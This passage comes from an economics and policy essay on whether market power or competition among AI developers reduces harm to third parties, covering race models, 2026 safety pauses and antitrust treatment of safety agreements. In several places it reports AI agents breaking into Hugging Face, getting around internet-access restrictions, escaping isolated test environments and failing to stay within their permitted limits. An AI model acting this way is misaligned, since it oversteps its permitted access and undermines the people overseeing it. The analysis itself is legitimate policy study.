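Oil is the best-measured real case. Members of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, hold back production to keep prices high. Asker and colleagues used cost data from virtually all the world's oil fields to estimate what a perfectly competitive industry would have produced, and compared this with actual production. They found that market power prevented about 67.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1970 and 2021, roughly the emissions from three years of oil consumption at the current rate.

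This total combines two opposing effects. People burned less oil, but a larger share of it came from fields outside OPEC, which tend to need more energy for extraction and refining. The drop in consumption had a far larger effect, which makes sense because extraction accounts for only about 11% of oil's emissions and most of the rest comes from burning it.

Asker and colleagues valued the avoided damage at $4,073 billion, more than market power cost the world economy in other ways. The figure depends heavily on their assumption that each tonne does $250 of damage. They also studied the world as a whole and did not calculate how much oil-importing countries lost by paying higher prices, so the result does not show that consumers should welcome OPEC. They say that they are not recommending the cartel.

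The evidence from electricity is more modest. *Do Oligopolists Pollute Less?* examines the market covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland in 1999. Companies able to influence the price cut their emissions by about 20% relative to other firms. Changes in costs explain about two-thirds of that reduction, so market power explains at most a third.

### Why a tax usually beats a monopoly

The tax in the example makes competitive companies behave as if the damage were their own cost, and welfare rises from 800 to 1,250. The same tax on the monopolist lowers welfare from 1,200 to 937.5, because it was already selling too little and the tax makes it sell even less. The government would have to pay the monopolist £20 per unit to get it to sell 50 units.

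This is Buchanan's result about corrective taxes, and it has exceptions. Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, showed that such a tax can still help when market power is small. For example, if four equal companies each chose how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, the tax would cut their total sales from 64 units to 40 and raise welfare from 1,152 to 1,200. With two or three companies, the tax would do more harm than good. The tax can also help when the damage is very large. At e = 60, a tax of £60 raises welfare under monopoly from 0 to 150.

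Another qualification applies when companies charge different customers different prices. *Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination* (2025) models the energy sector and finds conditions under which a shift in who buys partly offsets the loss from lower output.

The case for tolerating market power is much weaker if the government regulates the external cost directly. In the example, moving from monopoly to competition makes society 400 worse off without the tax and 312.5 better off with it. Under competition, a legal limit of 50 units would work as well as the tax. Vipra and Korinek recommended a similar combination for AI, with competition policy to keep the market open and separate standards, including safety standards, for the most capable models.

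However, a competition authority can't impose a pollution tax, and the government may be unwilling to. Hemel (2017), in *Monopoly Power, Political Power, and the Market for Bads*, asks whether an authority should then allow two producers of a harmful good to merge, since the merger would raise prices and reduce consumption. In the example with e = 30, the authority should allow it. But it would need a good estimate of the damage, and the neighbours would still bear 1,200 of that damage while the owners collected 1,600 in profit. The merged company might also spend some of that profit on lobbying against a tax.

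Market power can also be a wasteful way to reduce consumption. In Connecticut, a pricing rule for alcohol removes wholesalers' incentive to undercut one another. Conlon and Rao (2023), in *The Cost of Curbing Externalities with Market Power*, estimated that the state could replace the rule with taxes that would cut alcohol consumption by 10–11% without reducing consumer surplus, and would roughly triple its alcohol tax revenue. The rule pushes drinkers from premium brands towards cheap ones, which does little for public health because premium and cheap whisky contain about the same amount of alcohol per bottle.

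### When companies compete to exploit their users

In *AI, Antitrust and Privacy*, the law professor Maurice Stucke argues that more competition in AI could weaken privacy and increase manipulation if companies profit from both. The harm he describes falls mainly on users, so it differs from river pollution, which harms people who aren't the polluter's customers.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, a shorter version of the argument, calls such competition "toxic". Competition normally gives companies a reason to treat their users well. But many online services depend on behavioural advertising, which uses data about people to decide which adverts to show them. The article cites a CMA estimate that publishers earn around 70% less revenue without it. A company that respects privacy is therefore at a disadvantage, and a new competitor may just be another company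 collecting data.

AI could make this worse by improving the profiling and holding people's attention for longer. Meta's AI tools, for example, increased the time users spent on Facebook by 8%. Future systems might read a person's emotions from their face or voice and change an advert to suit their mood.

The 70% figure explains why a publisher won't give up tracking on its own. It doesn't show that a monopolist would behave better, because a monopolist can profit from the same data. Market power evidently didn't remove Google, Meta and Amazon's interest in profiling people. They took about half of the world's advertising spending in 2023, and their advertising revenues still grew by 23% to 47% over the next two years.

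Stucke doesn't propose to protect monopolies, and *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, which he wrote with Ariel Ezrachi, warns of the dangers of concentration in AI. He wants laws that ban manipulative design and make privacy the default, after which companies could compete to offer more privacy. The chemical example has a similar lesson, that competition is much more useful once the government has dealt with the damage.

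Manipulation of buyers differs from an external cost in who is harmed. Suppose a chatbot manipulates a lonely man into paying £30 for vitamins that are worth £10 to him. He is the buyer, so his £20 loss belongs in consumer surplus. An economist who relied on his willingness to pay would miss the loss, but a better measure of his interests would include it. Even a perfectly accurate measure of buyers' interests would leave out the damage to the chemical factory's neighbours.

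The difference also affects the case for regulation. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) points out that rules against external costs aren't paternalistic, because they don't protect people from their own choices. Supporters of a ban on behavioural advertising have to answer the charge of paternalism, but they can reply that manipulated users haven't chosen freely.

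Some harms in Stucke's account are external, such as the loss of investigative reporting if AI summaries take readers away from newspapers. Privacy harms can also be external, since data about one person often reveals something about another.

Competition may reduce harm of this last kind. Suppose a woman shares her shopping records and a shop infers that her brother would pay more than most people. The shop can then charge him more, unless it has several rivals he can buy from instead. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) models such a market and finds that enough competition between sellers makes the external effect disappear. But this result covers only harm that works through prices, and competition between sellers wouldn't help the brother if the data reached a blackmailer.

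### Where the example fits AI badly

The damage in the chemical example grows with every unit sold. The risk that a terrorist makes a virus with an AI model's help may depend more on how capable the best available model is. If a monopolist sells that model to half as many people at three times the price, the terrorist may still be one of the buyers. Suppose the expected damage is 1,000 however many units companies sell. The total would then be 2,200 under competition and 1,400 under monopoly, and competition would have the higher total at any level of damage that was the same in both cases. The damage might differ if competition brought more dangerous models to market sooner. Economists study this possibility in models of AI races.

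The example also treats e as fixed, although it depends on how careful companies are. Plott argued in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes* that a corrective tax should normally fall on a factory's smoke and not on its product, because a tax on smoke gives the factory a reason to install a filter. A tax on AI subscriptions would give a developer no reason to isolate its tests or block dangerous requests. If competition made companies careful enough to reduce e from 30 to below 25, it would do better than a monopoly that left e at 30. If competition made them less careful, the monopoly's advantage would grow.

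Risk varies even among one developer's sales. *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes* notes that a uniform tax is easy to design if each additional unit does the same harm. But one criminal may do nearly all the damage from a model that a million other people use to translate emails. A high price could drive away the translators and keep the criminal, if he expects to make a lot of money. As with OPEC, customers who leave may also turn to a supplier that does more damage, such as a developer with weaker safeguards.

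Much of OPEC's effect was to delay emissions, because someone can still burn the oil later. A monopolist might similarly release a dangerous model a year later than competing companies would have. The delay would be valuable if software companies used it to fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit. Otherwise, the same attacks might just happen a year later.

Finally, the harm from AI may be rare and very large. If one use in a billion causes £30 billion of damage, the average is £30 per use, the same as for a chemical that does £30 of damage every time. With 100 million uses a year, the chance of five years without a disaster would be about 60%. If disasters were half as likely, the average would be £15 per use and the chance would be about 78%. An authority could therefore learn little from five years without a disaster about which average was right, yet in the example monopoly does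 better than competition at £30 and worse at £15. A tax of £30 per use would raise £3 billion a year, a tenth of the cost of a single disaster.

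## How competition between AI developers affects safety

Competition can push AI developers to release dangerous models too early, but economists have also found conditions in which it makes them wait.

### The argument that rivalry lowers safety

The usual argument has three premises:

1. The first developer to release a new capability gains an advantage over its rivals.
2. Testing and safeguards take time and money that the developer could have spent on getting there first.
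3. The developer bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong.

A monopolist that pays for only a tenth of the damage it causes will also take too little care. Competition gives developers another reason to test less, because they fear losing customers while they test. A developer might spend three more months on tests if nobody else could release a similar model during that time.

The most doubtful premise is that being first is an advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons to believe it. A developer with more users collects more data to improve its model, a developer with the best model can use it to build the next one, and customers who have arranged their work around an AI system find it hard to switch. But *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) cites research suggesting that companies that enter later often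 do better. If that is true of AI, developers have less reason to hurry. The leading developer has also changed more than once since 2024, which suggests that a lead doesn't last long, though even a short one may be worth racing for if it attracts enough customers and investment.

The other two premises are easier to support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer that delays a release for more testing can lose market share to less cautious rivals. Companies also have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. The father who lost his savings to a cloned voice, for example, may never find out whose software the fraudster used.

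Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this argument into a formal model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which later papers build on. In the model, several teams try to create the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of a disaster. They found that the danger can increase with more teams, more hostility between teams, and better information about rivals, since a leader that knows someone is close behind risks being overtaken if it is too cautious. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits them with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives.

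*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a laboratory AI race developed less safely when they fell behind. This supports the idea that pressure from rivals changes behaviour, but the participants had much less at stake than a company that could be sued or lose its customers.

### Two firms and a dangerous product

In Choi and colleagues' model, two identical firms each have a new AI product that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm can either deploy its product or spend the period testing it and then decide whether to deploy it.

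- If the product is safe, it makes a profit in every period in which the firm sells it. Two firms selling at the same time share the market equally.
- If the product is unsafe, it causes a disaster as soon as the firm deploys it. The firm pays compensation, which may be much less than the harm to society, and withdraws the product.
- If only one firm deploys early and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other firm arrives.
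- Tests never raise a false alarm, but they can miss a danger. Deployment always reveals it.

If two competing firms use similar methods, a disaster at one is evidence that the other's product is dangerous too.

The table applies the model to two invented cases. In both, the whole market yields £100 million in profit per period, and the two products are equally likely to be both safe or both unsafe. In the "big head start" case, a firm that deploys alone keeps 80% of the market, the compensation is £120 million, and tests find every danger. In the "small head start" case, the firm keeps 55%, the compensation is £160 million, and each firm's test has a 70% chance of finding the danger.

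| | Big head start | Small head start |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit if both deploy early | £20m each | £10m each |
| Expected profit if both wait | £25m each | £4.6m each |
| Expected profit if only one deploys early | £30m for that firm, £10m for the other | −£2.5m for that firm, £22.5m for the other |
| What the firms choose | Both deploy early | Both wait |
| Chance of a disaster if both deploy early | 50% | 50% |
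| Chance of a disaster if both wait | 0% | 25.5% |

If deploying early gives a firm a big head start, each firm does better by deploying early, whatever its rival does. It earns £30 million instead of £25 million if its rival waits, and £20 million instead of £10 million if its rival deploys early. Both therefore deploy early and earn £20 million each, although each would have earned £25 million if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and it exposes the public to a 50% chance of a disaster that testing would have prevented.

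Whether the firms deploy early depends on how much of the market the first to deploy would keep. If it kept less than 60%, both firms would wait. If it kept between 60% and 70%, each would deploy early only if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues describe this as a fear of missing out, and find that it greatly widens the range of conditions in which a race to the bottom can happen.

Similar technology also makes a race more likely. A head start is useful mainly if the rival's product is also safe, because otherwise there is no rival to compete with. In the example, the chance that both products are safe is 50%. If the two risks were independent, that chance would be 25%, and neither firm would deploy early, even with a big head start, unless it expected the other to.

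When deploying first gives a firm only a small head start, each firm wants the other to go first. A firm that waits while its rival deploys learns for certain whether its own product is safe, and earns £22.5 million without risking having to pay compensation. So both wait, and earn less than half of what they would have earned by deploying together.

Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but they mean only that more entry would raise the firms' combined profits. In the example, waiting roughly halves the chance of a disaster. They find that when a disaster would be very harmful and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first, society is best off if neither firm deploys early. A competition authority that saw two developers delaying deployment might suspect a lack of rivalry, even though the delay was protecting outsiders.

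Whether firms race also depends on how dangerous the product is. Some products are too risky to be worth releasing untested for a single period's profit. The less dangerous of these tend to produce a race to the bottom. As harm becomes more likely, firms start to wait for one another, and eventually neither would deploy early even without a competitor.

Higher compensation solves only part of the problem. Choi and colleagues' formula sets the right compensation at £300 million for a disaster that would do £900 million of damage, if consumers gain £2 for every £1 of profit. A firm that paid for all the damage would be too cautious, because it receives only a third of the benefits. This level of compensation makes the firms' combined interests match society's, but each firm can still gain by deploying before the other.

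Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can end the harm by withdrawing its product. A developer can do this with a chatbot it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded or a virus that someone has released. In their model, firms also choose only when to deploy, not how much to spend on safety. There are always two firms, so the model can't show whether five developers would be more dangerous than three.

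### A race to general AI

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between varying numbers of firms to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes AGI less likely to cause an existential catastrophe but delays its arrival.

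The three economists assume that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe hurts every firm, whether or not it caused the catastrophe or was still in the race, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work. By contrast, most external costs don't hurt the company that causes them. The voice-cloning company, for example, loses nothing when a fraudster robs the father.

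The main result is that having more firms speeds up the race to AGI and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed because it has more rivals to beat. For instance, two firms with $100 billion between them might spend $60 billion on speed and $40 billion on safety, while five firms with the same total might spend $80 billion on speed and $20 billion on safety.

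The result is less certain if new firms bring new money. If five firms had $250 billion in total and spent 20% of it on safety, they would spend $50 billion, compared with $40 billion for the original two. But they would also spend $200 billion on speed. Whether AGI became safer would depend on how much the extra safety work achieved in the shorter time available.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though they expect to lose from AGI. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion to a firm if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe would cost each firm $300 billion, and the chance of one is 30%. Reaching AGI then has an expected value of −$20 billion, so a firm with no rivals would stop. But if four others will continue anyway, a firm that quits still expects to lose $90 billion. If it stays and has a one in five chance of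 winning, it expects to lose only $76 billion. It would stay even if its presence raised the chance of a catastrophe to 34%.

A company's leaders could sincerely warn about AGI while spending billions on building it. They might also support regulation for selfish reasons, because a rule that slows every firm would let theirs slow down without losing ground to rivals. A firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly may get a similar benefit, since its rivals then feel less pressure and should slow down too.

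Other models suggest that a voluntary slowdown would be fragile. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms risk a disaster whenever their technology gets ahead of a steadily improving level of safety. The leader can sometimes pause to let safety or its rival catch up, but the firm that is behind always races. Both firms may also race all the time, even if safety improves almost as fast as they can develop AI. Pausing becomes easier to sustain if the firms take some of the harm to society into account. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, pausing becomes harder to sustain in a related model by Fudenberg and Koh if firms can hide their capabilities from each other.

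Concern about safety can make a race worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "saviour premium", the extra reason a developer has to be first if it thinks its rival is less safe. If a developer believes it has a 95% chance of deploying AGI safely and its rival has a 90% chance, and a disaster would cost it $1,000 billion, then being first is worth an extra $50 billion to it. Two developers can each believe they are the safer one, and then both will hurry even though at least one of them is wrong.

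### Why competition might improve safety

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can create pressure to take risks, but adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Most simply, customers may prefer safe products. A bank won't want an AI agent that leaks its clients' data, so a developer with better security can win the bank's business.

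Customers can reward developers for safety only if they can tell how safe the products are. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) therefore proposed enforceable minimum standards, combined with a market that rewards developers for exceeding them. It predicted that, without common standards, some companies would cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences.

Even well-informed customers mostly pay for safeguards that protect themselves. A bank has a reason to pay more for an agent that protects its data, but less reason to pay more for one that refuses to help a stranger make a virus. It may still care about that refusal if a scandal at the developer would embarrass it, or because its managers want to prevent harm to others. Some customers will prefer weaker safeguards, since a model with strict ones sometimes refuses harmless requests too.

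Rivals can also expose one another's failures, since a developer that finds a serious flaw in a competitor's model could win customers by publishing it. A monopolist might be able to keep a flaw in its own model quiet. But a developer whose model has the same flaw as its competitor's may prefer to say nothing. Competition also doesn't seem to force developers to be very open about their own accidents. If the allegations in California's lawsuit are correct, OpenAI did not tell the public about most of the incidents in which it lost control of agents, even though it had strong rivals at the time.

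Having several suppliers also makes society less vulnerable to a failure at one company, as the CMA noted in 2024. *Competition and Risk*, which is about mergers in general, explains that a merger leaves customers with fewer suppliers to spread this risk across. A merger can also weaken a company's incentive to invest in resilience, because a resilient company can win business when a rival has a crisis, and the merger leaves it with fewer rivals.

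Having several suppliers instead of one makes some types of harm less likely and others more likely. Suppose 100 hospitals need an AI system, and each supplier's system has an independent 2% chance of failing badly in a given year. With one supplier, there is a 2% chance that the systems at all 100 hospitals fail together. With four suppliers serving 25 hospitals each, the chance that all four systems fail in the same year is almost zero, but the chance that at least one fails rises to about 8%.

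Four suppliers are probably better for hospitals, because hospitals whose systems still work can take patients from those whose systems have failed. This benefit shrinks if all four suppliers build on the same underlying model, because they may then fail together. A terrorist who wants help with a virus needs only one badly protected model, so the 8% is the relevant figure for that risk.

Concentrated control of AI could itself harm people who don't use it. Vipra and Korinek warn that dominant developers might gain too much influence over the officials who regulate them. A developer with that influence could weaken safety rules that protect everyone. Choi and colleagues add that a few companies may decide what AI researchers study, because academics lack the computing power and data to pursue their own questions.

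Vipra and Korinek also saw an advantage in concentration, since a dominant developer may take safety more seriously and feel less pressure to release products quickly. The same company might test its models for longer than five competitors would, but also use its political influence to avoid outside checks on those tests. The case for concentration is strongest if the main danger comes from haste and a government can still supervise the company.

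### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy on handling dangerous AI. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The new condition refers to competitors, so it is unusually direct evidence that caution puts a developer at a greater disadvantage when it has rivals. It doesn't show that Anthropic went on to test its models less carefully. The company could also believe that the world would be no safer if it stopped while less careful developers continued, which is the reasoning behind the saviour premium. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this belief from an ordinary wish to keep up with competitors.

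Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic two weeks before the new policy took effect. Choi and colleagues quote his letter, in which he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". This is one former employee's account, and he doesn't name competition as the source of the pressure in the quoted passage.

Competition doesn't seem to have stopped OpenAI from delaying work over safety concerns. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until late August. In September it paused training on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the planned October release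 of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was allowed to do.

These decisions show that a leading developer can slow down on its own despite strong competition, but competition could still be harmful. The pauses came after accidents, and competition might have contributed to the haste that led to those accidents. OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to be careful, so a monopolist in the same position might have paused for at least as long.

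OpenAI's decision to withhold the release is more informative than the pauses in training, because customers could have gone to a competitor for a new model. But the decision is consistent with the race models. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm waits despite competition if the danger is likely enough, and OpenAI had just seen its AI model fail a test. The delay may also have done it little commercial harm, since it had only begun releasing the previous version of Astra in September.

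Better evidence would show how developers behave when a rival is about to launch. If a developer usually tests its models for eight weeks but shortens this to five whenever a competitor announces a release, competition is probably the reason. Internal schedules and emails, which the CMA and the FTC can demand in their inquiries, could confirm it.

### How three remedies could affect outsiders

Pryor argues in *What happens when digital competition policy meets AI?* that competition interventions in digital markets have often relied on faulty economic assumptions, and that similar mistakes with AI could undermine its safe development. This danger is more serious with some remedies than with others.

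**Wider access to compute** would probably raise the risk to outsiders if it brought more companies into the race to build the most capable models. If the supply of accelerators stayed the same, more developers would share a fixed pool of resources, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. The risk would be greater still if the newcomers had weaker safeguards than the companies that lost capacity.

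Access to computing power would be more likely to lower the risk if it went to people outside the race. Choi and colleagues suggest giving academics more compute and data, partly because a greater variety of methods would make AI systems less likely to share flaws. UChicago Harris describes a finding that a publicly supported project that put safety before speed could encourage private developers to be more careful. But a competition authority might find it hard to justify an order that favoured safety researchers, because those researchers may never compete with the leading developers.

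Giving existing developers more compute could make AI safer or more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. If there are few enough firms for AGI to be worth having, the extra resources also make it safer, because each firm puts enough of them into safety. If there are more firms than that, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous. An authority would therefore need to know how developers expected to use additional capacity, which it couldn't learn just by counting accelerators.

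**Easier switching between models** is more likely to help. Switching costs are one reason a head start lasts. In the example above, reducing the first firm's share from 80% to 55% would be enough to stop the race. A business that could move its settings and past conversations to another assistant in a day would have less reason to choose whichever one launched first. Easier switching would also let hospitals change supplier quickly after a failure.

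Easier switching could still raise the risk if customers compared only price, speed and how rarely a model refused a request, because a developer with strict safeguards would then lose customers faster than before. Easier switching is therefore safest when customers can also compare security, and when minimum standards cover dangers to outsiders that customers have little reason to check.

Choi and colleagues support open models because these models give customers more alternatives to the leading companies. But developers can't withdraw an open model if it proves dangerous, and the paper's results partly depend on their being able to do so. Helping customers move between models that developers can still withdraw avoids this problem.

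**Separating cloud companies from developers** has the least predictable effect. A cloud company that has invested billions in a developer may press it to release products that bring in revenue. Separation could therefore give the developer more time for testing, but only if it found patient investors elsewhere. If it had to raise money every six months by demonstrating a better model, it might hurry more than before.

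Separation could also change how much a developer has to lose. In the earlier example, a developer worth $50 billion refuses to spend $2 billion to remove a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. If the developer were part of a company worth $500 billion, and all of that company's assets were at risk, the owners' expected loss would rise from $500 million to $5 billion, so they would pay for the precaution. Separating a developer from such a parent could therefore make the developer less careful. The argument is much weaker for a cloud company that only holds shares in a developer, because a shareholder normally can't lose more than it invested.

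Separating cloud companies from AI developers might also change the number of competitors. An independent cloud company would have no developer of its own to favour, so it might rent servers to several new ones, increasing the pressure to race. But if separation cut off the money developers need for the next generation of models, some would drop out. The race might then become safer, although an authority trying to increase competition would consider the remedy a failure.

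## Legal ways to count harm to third parties

Competition law sometimes lets an authority or a minister consider effects on people who buy nothing in the market. Companies that agree to compete less can defend the agreement by pointing to its benefits, and some authorities will count benefits to the wider public. In the UK, a minister can also bring the public interest into a market investigation.

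### When rivals may agree to compete less

Article 101(1) of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the UK's Competition Act 1998 contains nearly the same rule. Such an agreement is still lawful if it meets four conditions. As Slaughter and May explains, the companies have to prove all of them:

- The agreement produces "objective, concrete and verifiable" gains.
- The companies couldn't achieve those gains without restricting competition.
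- Consumers receive a fair share of the gains, enough to outweigh the harm to them.
- The companies still compete in some respect, such as price.

"Consumers" here normally means the buyers of the product, including businesses. A gain to anyone else is an out-of-market benefit. Suppose paint makers agree to stop using a cheap but dirty solvent. Buyers pay £10 million more a year for paint and get £4 million worth of cleaner air, while people who live near the factories get £20 million worth. Society is £14 million better off, but the agreement is illegal if the authority counts only what buyers receive.

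### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In 2013 Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors planned to replace all ordinary chicken with the "Chicken of Tomorrow". The birds would live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21. Supermarkets sold 95% of the chicken Dutch consumers bought, so shoppers would have had few other places to buy the cheaper kind.

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) tested the plan against the four conditions. It asked more than 1,600 people to choose between imaginary products that differed in price and in how the birds had lived (van der Veer 2015, *Valuing Sustainability*). Someone who picks a kilo at €9 over one produced less humanely at €8 values the better treatment at €1 or more.

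ACM estimated from many such choices that consumers would pay an extra 82 cents per kilo for the plan's benefits, mostly for the sake of the animals. The measures would cost €1.46 per kilo. ACM assumed producers would pass on the whole cost, which would leave consumers 64 cents per kilo worse off. In January 2015 it announced that the plan did not qualify for an exemption.

The chickens stood to gain most from the plan, but ACM counted their welfare only as far as shoppers were willing to pay for it. Similarly, if an authority asked only AI customers what they would pay to prevent an AI-assisted attack, it would count the lives of potential victims only as far as those customers were willing to pay to protect them.

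ACM also doubted that the supermarkets needed an agreement, because they already sold chicken from better farms. Van der Veer found this unconvincing because the better chicken was a niche product, and a supermarket that dropped the cheapest chicken on its own might have lost many customers to its rivals.

Later events supported ACM's position. ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* (2020) reports that, without any agreement, virtually all the chicken on sale by then came from better conditions than the plan had promised. Independent welfare labels had helped, and the market share of labelled chicken almost doubled between 2014 and 2018. Labels work when shoppers care about what they describe, so they would do less for a safeguard that protects only third parties.

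### Benefits to people outside the market

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors allow for "collective benefits". Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines* describes this allowance as narrow, because the buyers must belong to the group that benefits or substantially overlap with it.

The European Commission illustrates the rule with a hypothetical agreement among all washing machine makers to phase out their least efficient models, which account for about 35% of sales. People who would have bought one of these pay at least €40 to €70 more, but the average buyer saves that much on electricity and water within one to two years. Buyers also share in the benefits of cleaner air and water, since they make up most of the population. The Commission thinks the agreement would probably qualify for exemption.

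This is an easy case because buyers gain even without counting the environmental benefits. The Commission also gives no credit for reducing pollution that other rules, such as the EU's cap on carbon emissions, already address. By the same logic, a safety agreement would get less credit if the law already required most of what the developers promised.

The UK's rule is more generous, but only for climate change. The CMA's *Green agreements guidance* (October 2023) allows businesses that make an agreement to combat climate change to count its benefits to all UK consumers, whether or not they buy the product. Slaughter and May reports that the CMA based this on the "exceptional nature of the harms posed by climate change".

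Cardell had described limits to this approach in a speech that Macfarlanes quotes. Buyers must be among the people who benefit, and the agreement must make a substantial and demonstrable contribution in line with well-established national or international goals. The CMA doesn't expect to take action against agreements that follow the guidance. For other environmental agreements, it still compares the costs and benefits to buyers.

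Holmes (2023), in a joint response to the draft with the environmental law group ClientEarth, urged the CMA to go further. He wanted it to treat "other systemic existential threats", such as the loss of biodiversity, the same way as climate change, and to count benefits to consumers worldwide. The CMA limited its special rule to the climate and to UK consumers.

### A small reduction in a very large risk

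The CMA's reasoning about climate change seems to fit some dangers from AI. A pandemic that began with a virus engineered with the help of an AI model would be an exceptional harm, and most of its victims would have had nothing to do with the model. But a safety agreement would usually make such a disaster only slightly less likely.

Suppose several developers agree to delay a model for more tests. The disaster they fear would kill 500,000 people in Britain, and the authority values each life at £2 million. The delay costs UK buyers £40 million, and buyers make up a fifth of the population.

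| | Tests cut the chance by 1 in 10,000 | Tests cut the chance by 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 50 | 5 |
| Value to everyone in the UK | £100m | £10m |
| Value to buyers | £20m | £2m |
| Cost to buyers | £40m | £40m |
| Counting only buyers | Benefits too small | Benefits too small |
| Counting everyone in the UK | Benefits large enough | Benefits too small |

Counting everyone changes the result in the left-hand column, and so would a larger group of buyers. If half the population used the model, buyers alone would receive £50 million of the benefit, and the agreement could pass without a special rule. The agreement in the Commission's washing-machine example passes partly because so many people buy washing machines.

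But the two columns differ only in an estimate that nobody can check. An authority can calculate roughly how much carbon an agreement would save and compare it with official targets. It has no comparable way to measure how much three months of tests reduce the chance of an engineered pandemic. The developers would have to prove their figure, and an estimate of "1 in 10,000" based on a few experts' judgement might not count as verifiable.

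A survey like ACM's would probably not help. People find it hard to put a price on very small risks, and many would pay about the same to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 as one of 1 in 100,000. Van der Veer made the related criticism in 2015 that a test based on consumers' valuations favours causes that are already well known.

Authorities can get better evidence about harms that happen more often. If developers could show that a shared security method had halved the number of tests in which agents escaped their isolated environment, an authority could estimate the benefit from real incidents. An agreement about cyberattacks might therefore qualify more easily than one about pandemics, even though a pandemic would be far worse.

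The CMA's climate rule wouldn't cover either agreement. Developers would have to rely on the CMA's general guidance on agreements between competitors. Stephenson Harwood's *A "Green" Light or a Cautious Approach* says companies should read that guidance alongside the green guidance. The CMA could write a similar rule for AI, but its guidance doesn't bind the courts, so a customer could still sue.

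### Sharing the results of safety tests

Two frontier developers might agree to tell each other within 48 hours whenever a test shows that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. They would also share the test so that each could check its own models. Both would remain free to set prices and release what they like.

This agreement would probably be lawful in the EU, the UK and the US. It barely restricts competition, and both companies' customers get a safer product, so there may be no need to count out-of-market benefits. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models.

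The main danger is that the results might also reveal launch dates and commercial plans. If one developer learned that its rival's next model was nine months away, it could keep its own prices high until then. It might also use the information to decide how much testing it could skip, since some models of technology races predict more danger when rivals know each other's progress. The developers could reduce this problem by sending results to an independent body that removes these details.

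*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines such agreements under US law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts normally apply it in one of two ways. Under the per se rule, they automatically condemn price fixing, market sharing and similar agreements. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm to competition.

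Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that most safety collaborations would survive the rule of reason, but that fear of a lawsuit could still discourage companies. It is hard to tell how strong this fear is. Anthropic has asked for clearer rules, but it also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which six large companies agreed to share safety information in 2025. Felstead suggests that antitrust fears may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models, but each company may have wanted to keep its unreleased models secret.

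He proposes several ways to make the law clearer:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees the rule of reason for joint research under a contract. Companies that notify the authorities of a joint venture can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. Felstead thinks joint tests would probably qualify.
- A 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. Congress could pass a similar exemption for AI risks, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted one.
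- The FTC and the Justice Department could replace their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department for a "business review" of a planned agreement.

The old guidelines would not have given frontier developers much certainty. Companies could rely on a "safety zone" if their combined market share was no more than 20%, or if at least three independent research efforts could take the place of their joint one. A business review also has limits, because the department may decline to say what it would do, and it can still sue after saying it won't.

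Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, opposed withdrawing the guidelines, so Felstead saw some chance of new ones. Since then, the American authorities do not seem to have issued official guidance on safety agreements between AI developers.

### Agreeing to delay a model

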